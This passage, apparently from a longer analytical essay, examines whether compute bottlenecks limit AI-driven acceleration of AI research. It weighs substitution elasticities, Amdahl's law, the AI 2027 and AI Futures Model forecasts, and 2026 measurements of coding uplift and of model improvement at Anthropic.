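Before adjusting for quality and diversity, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 7 by 3 to get 21, which falls between the last two rows. Their calculation implicitly assumes that the inputs substitute fairly easily. Extending the 40% survey figure evenly, for example, amounts to setting ρ to zero and α to 0.4. Amdahl's law fits the same 40% if α is one sixth, so a single survey answer isn't enough to choose between the two. Under Amdahl's law, researchers working 30 times faster would speed up progress about 5 times instead of 8, and no amount of extra labor could raise this above 6.

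Better research taste could still allow progress to exceed such a ceiling, because choosing more informative experiments has the same effect as adding chips. AI 2027's later multipliers depend on this. With equal weights, even unlimited labor could produce a 250-fold speedup only if ρ were above about −0.13, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if ρ were above about −0.09.

Epoch AI had argued that ρ might be about −0.4, based on an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson thought it was probably between −0.2 and 0. Estimates like Epoch's come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. As algorithms become more efficient, a laboratory can run more experiments of a given kind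 on the same chips. Davidson found a ceiling below 10 implausible but acknowledged that a skeptic could accept one. He gave a 10–40% chance that better software alone would deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. He imagined a world whose only AI researcher is Bob, a slow thinker with all of today's chips. Bob could conclude from Epoch's number that billions of superintelligences would make progress only a few times faster than he does, yet today's companies are vastly faster than Bob. The ceiling depends on how scarce labor is at the start, and nobody has shown that labor and computing power are in balance now. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the formula, but less so if K stands for near-frontier experiments.

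The formula also describes only a single moment. As *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* points out, it omits how accumulated discoveries make the same chips and researchers more productive later. A low ceiling would limit the initial jump in speed, but the ceiling could rise as algorithms improve.

### Weak links in research

The same mathematics applies to any research that depends on many tasks. When tasks complement each other, the weakest ones largely determine the result. The economist Benjamin Jones models research this way in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) and notes that Amdahl's law is again the case where the exponent is −1.

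Jones adds a budget to Amdahl's law, so when AI makes some tasks almost free, a laboratory can spend the savings on the others. Suppose machines account for a third of the research budget and become infinitely productive. Under Amdahl's law alone, research would become 1.5 times faster, but spending the savings on the remaining tasks makes it 2.25 times faster. If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks people do, the maximum speedup rises to 4 times, and if it takes over 90% of them, to 225 times. Making AI better at the tasks it already does therefore matters much less than extending it to new tasks.

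These limits assume that the laboratory can buy more of whatever remains scarce, whereas AI 2027 holds the supply of chips roughly fixed. Jones also shows that if AI can perform only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment like microscopes or particle accelerators, the 2.25 falls to 1.44. He expects enormous gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, and modest ones where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research has features of both, since it produces software but runs experiments on expensive machines.

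Jones cites earlier work that estimated the exponent in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found about −1 for the median field. That would count against AI 2027, but the work compared different combinations of people and didn't measure whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made the first estimate for AI research. It used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If computing power and researchers substitute easily for each other, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58,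 which implies no ceiling.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could run. Because the largest models grew so quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

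The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. Their second version therefore assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warned that it could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed. The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different measure of the price of computing power. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, although with equal weights the ceiling would be over 300.

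Research in 2026 has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) takes its elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, from an existing economic model rather than measuring it. That elasticity also describes how well one research task substitutes for another. AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the paper explicitly leaves out the possibility that experiment compute holds it back.

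A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, proposes randomizing compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

How companies divide their computing power offers a rough clue to whether it is the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently thought more AI labor was worth some loss of experiment compute. But we can't tell how large that loss was without knowing the original share.

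## Revised forecasts and measured speedups, December 2025 to late 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast behind AI 2027 with the AI Futures Model, in which faster coding can speed up research only up to a limit. During 2026, researchers tried to measure how much AI was already speeding up work at AI companies. Both are relevant to the part of Newman's objection that remained after the April exchange, about the period when AI does much but not all of AI research.

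### Coding, research taste and chips

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than AI 2027's superhuman coder (SC), which must also far outpace the staff it replaces. To estimate when the AC will arrive, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the "time horizon" that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures for each new model. The time horizon is the length of the coding tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured in hours of skilled human work.

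In the model, coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. Extra coders help little once every chip is in use. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labor would make research about 15 times faster if research taste stayed at today's level. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when about 7% of the work is not sped up. So, as in AI 2027, speedups in the hundreds have to come mainly from better research taste.

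Lifland also explained when this process would feed on itself. Making software ten times more efficient requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10^β, where β is larger if new ideas are harder to find. The more efficient software yields AI with better taste, which multiplies the pace of research by 10^M. If M is greater than β, each doubling of that pace takes less time than the last, even with no new chips. From these definitions, the ratio of one doubling time to the one before is

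b = 2^(β/M − 1)

AI 2027's median assumptions gave a b of about 0.7. The new median is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Five doublings, a 32-fold increase in pace, take 2.8 times as long as the first alone if b is 0.7, and 7.4 times as long if it is 1.2. The uncertainty is large. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. The AI Futures Project based that estimate on how long AI had taken to go from weak to strong human performance at other skills.

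The calculation of b leaves out new chips, but the full model includes them, so a takeoff can continue even if better taste alone can't sustain it. After adjusting the model's output, Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from the AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

### How much of Newman's case the revision concedes

With Lifland's median assumptions, the old method put the SC in January 2027 and the new one puts it in December 2031, about five years later. Smaller speedups before the SC arrives account for about two of those years. Counting experiment compute, which the old calculation of the SC's date left out, adds another year. Slower expected growth in chips and staff also adds a year, as do revised estimates of other quantities, mainly the growth of time horizons.

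Newman had argued that people would have to build an SC with the help of less complete AIs, and that those AIs would help less than the forecast implied. The revision matches that conclusion, but his reasoning explains only part of the two-year delay. Another part comes from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. The old method assumed that AI which doubled the speed of research would double the rate of progress indefinitely, but discoveries become harder as they accumulate. Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that speeds research up a million times but makes hardly any progress because the algorithms it works on are already close to perfect.

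The rest of the two years comes from how the speedup grows between today's AI and the superhuman coder (SC). The old method gave an AI halfway to the SC half of the SC's speedup on a logarithmic scale, or a little more than a factor of 2. The new model gives it much less. Half of the difference came from a programming bug and half from an optimistic choice of method. The new model also has AI take over coding tasks gradually, so the tasks it can't yet do limit the overall speedup, as Newman said they would.

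Newman's bottleneck argument applies much less in the model after full automation, because a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) leaves no work to be done at human pace. The median takeoff is slower because of diminishing returns and slower gains in research taste.

### The forecasts move closer again

By the spring of 2026, the forecasters had reversed some of the delay. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than they expected, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. They also cited the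 rapid growth in revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All of this is evidence that AI had become better at coding, which Newman had expected, but it is little evidence of how much research had sped up as a result.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, comes closer to a test of Newman's argument because it builds in his main assumption. Kwa's model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. AI never automates all of AI research, no task can substitute for another, and superhuman research taste plays no part. If AI automates a share f of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest, research labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, as in Amdahl's law. Kwa combined this with the number of researchers L and computing power C:

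research output = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most show 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. So research can speed up enormously within a decade even if Amdahl's law holds and some work always needs people.

But most of that growth doesn't come from automation. Kwa's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 99% automation, labor is 100 times as productive, and raising 100 to those powers gives a speedup of 1.6 to 5 for a company with the same chips and staff. The larger totals depend on computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. AI 2027's multipliers also hold computing power roughly fixed, so the 1.6-to-5 range is the one to compare with them. It is much closer to Newman's expectations than to the 25-fold speedup that AI 2027 assigned to an SAR.

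### How much faster is coding?

Kwa guessed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, for a labor uplift of 1.33 to 2. The uplift has been hard to measure. In the most rigorous attempt, METR (2026) had experienced open-source developers list their upcoming tasks, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A second round began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first round took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.2, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, an uplift of 1.04, though neither result rules out zero effect.

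METR thinks these figures are too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but a person 20 hours. Other developers wouldn't take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

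At the other extreme, the geometric mean of answers to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff was a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the question's wording and say how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because of problems including its sample size and framing. In its own survey, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and in the value of what people produced. These gains can differ widely if AI makes people much faster at tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

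Personal estimates by Greenblatt and Kokotajlo fall in between. Greenblatt put the uplift for all AI research labor at 1.7, and Kokotajlo put the uplift for coding alone at 2. Kokotajlo treated METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound and also took the staff survey and Greenblatt's figure into account.

In its delayed second-quarter update, the latest of 2026, the AI Futures Project used Kokotajlo's estimate as the starting point for a new way to forecast the AC. The method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially and that coding is fully automated when the uplift reaches about 20. Kokotajlo's median doubling time was five months. The table applies this method to each uplift estimate and also includes a doubling time of 3.5 months.

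| Present coding uplift | Estimate | Months to AC if uplift − 1 doubles every 5 months | Every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR trial, new recruits | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 | METR trial, returning developers | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 | 9 |

The lowest and highest estimates give dates only about two and a half years apart if the growth continues, but the evidence for that growth is weak. The 3.5-month figure comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after adjusting for the later model being unusually strong for its date. The 1.25 was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean, so the two aren't directly comparable. Newman's objection also applies to the extrapolation itself, since he would expect the last few tasks to be much harder to automate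 than the first.

Forecasts based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, and the forecasters slightly shortened their overall timelines. The AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027. The speedup of AI research lagged well behind the other indicators, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup.

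Two changes made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. One of the three forecasters also gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make the step from the AC to an AI matching top experts at nearly everything take at least six months. The forecaster's reason, which is close to Newman's original complaint, was that real AI research has more interacting stages than the model does. But the same forecaster cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, which Newman had expected AI to acquire late. These tests used tasks with checkable answers, though, which Newman regarded as the easy case.

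### Twice the pace at Anthropic

All these estimates concern labor, but in November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast the models themselves were improving. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

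The main evidence is an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

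METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on Newman's argument, but outsiders can't check it. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

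The doubling surprised some of those who had followed the question most closely. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast is compatible with his labor uplift of 1.7. If labor and computing power count equally and neither imposes a ceiling, multiplying labor by 1.7 multiplies the rate of progress by the square root of 1.7, or about 1.3.

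METR's figure also differs from AI 2027's progress multiplier. It compares two periods, whereas the multiplier compares progress with and without AI on the same chips, and it counts everything that made the models better, including larger training runs. Suppose those runs account for half of progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, and that this half continued at its old pace. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it would have to make software progress about 2.4 times as fast to explain the figure of 1.9, or about 1.6 times as fast to explain the lower figure of 1.4. The true multiplier is higher if discoveries have also become harder to make, and lower if companies have tuned their models to the benchmarks. AI 2027 forecast a speedup of 1.5 in early 2026 and 5 when the superhuman coder arrives.

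### Forty-five times the code

Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Amdahl's law might explain the gap between 45 times the code and twice the progress. If coding took half of researchers' time and became 45 times faster, research as a whole would go 1.96 times as fast.

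But in that case researchers would also produce only 1.96 times as much code, because the same steps need the same amount of code. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be using far more code for each advance. Some of the extra code may make better use of scarce chips, as Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted, and some is probably of little value. In METR's trial, developers reported that AI changed which tasks they took on and how much documentation and testing they added.

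The figures are also consistent with a speedup that has no upper limit. Suppose code counts for half of research labor, labor counts for half of progress, and in each case more of one input can always make up for less of the other. Then 45 times as much code is equivalent to 6.7 times as much labor, which speeds up progress 2.6 times, or less if some of the code is useless. The gap between the growth in code and the speedup in progress therefore shows that code is a poor measure of progress, but we can't use it to determine whether the speedup is close to its limit.

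The 90% figure has a similar problem, because it measures the share of lines rather than of working time, and engineers still have to decide what to build and review the results. Anthropic came closer to measuring the work itself in a September 2026 post. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even if Claude's share had taken people no time, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. Unless the estimate is too low, most of the doubling must have come from help with work that people led, or from better choices of what to do.

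In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study of coding outside AI companies in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Newman would expect this pattern when AI speeds up one stage of a process and people still do the others. The pattern may not carry over fully to an AI laboratory, which doesn't have to find customers for the code it uses in its own experiments.

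### Newman's signs

None of these measurements breaks down speedups by task, which Newman had asked for. The rise in Claude-led work from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that the gains are spreading beyond a few tasks, which favors the forecast.

He also proposed watching whether people had to supervise AI as closely as before. The evidence on this also leans toward the forecast, since some developers in METR's trial now run several agents at once or do other work while an agent finishes. But at Anthropic, people still supervise even the work that Claude leads. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI but does not yet have a system that could develop its own successor.

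His comparison between AI research and other jobs is harder to make, because a 30% rise in software releases and a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores measure different things. If AI is helping its own developers more than other programmers, a superintelligent AI researcher could still be a long way from superintelligence in general. Lifland allowed for a long gap in the AXRP interview, recorded before the spring update. His median for the time from the AC to ASI was two years, but his 80th percentile was about ten.

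The two questions that Newman considered central after the April exchange remain open. One was about messy tasks, but METR's finding covers well-specified ones. The other was what AI could achieve with a roughly fixed supply of chips. AI companies have not yet had to find out, because their computing power has kept growing.
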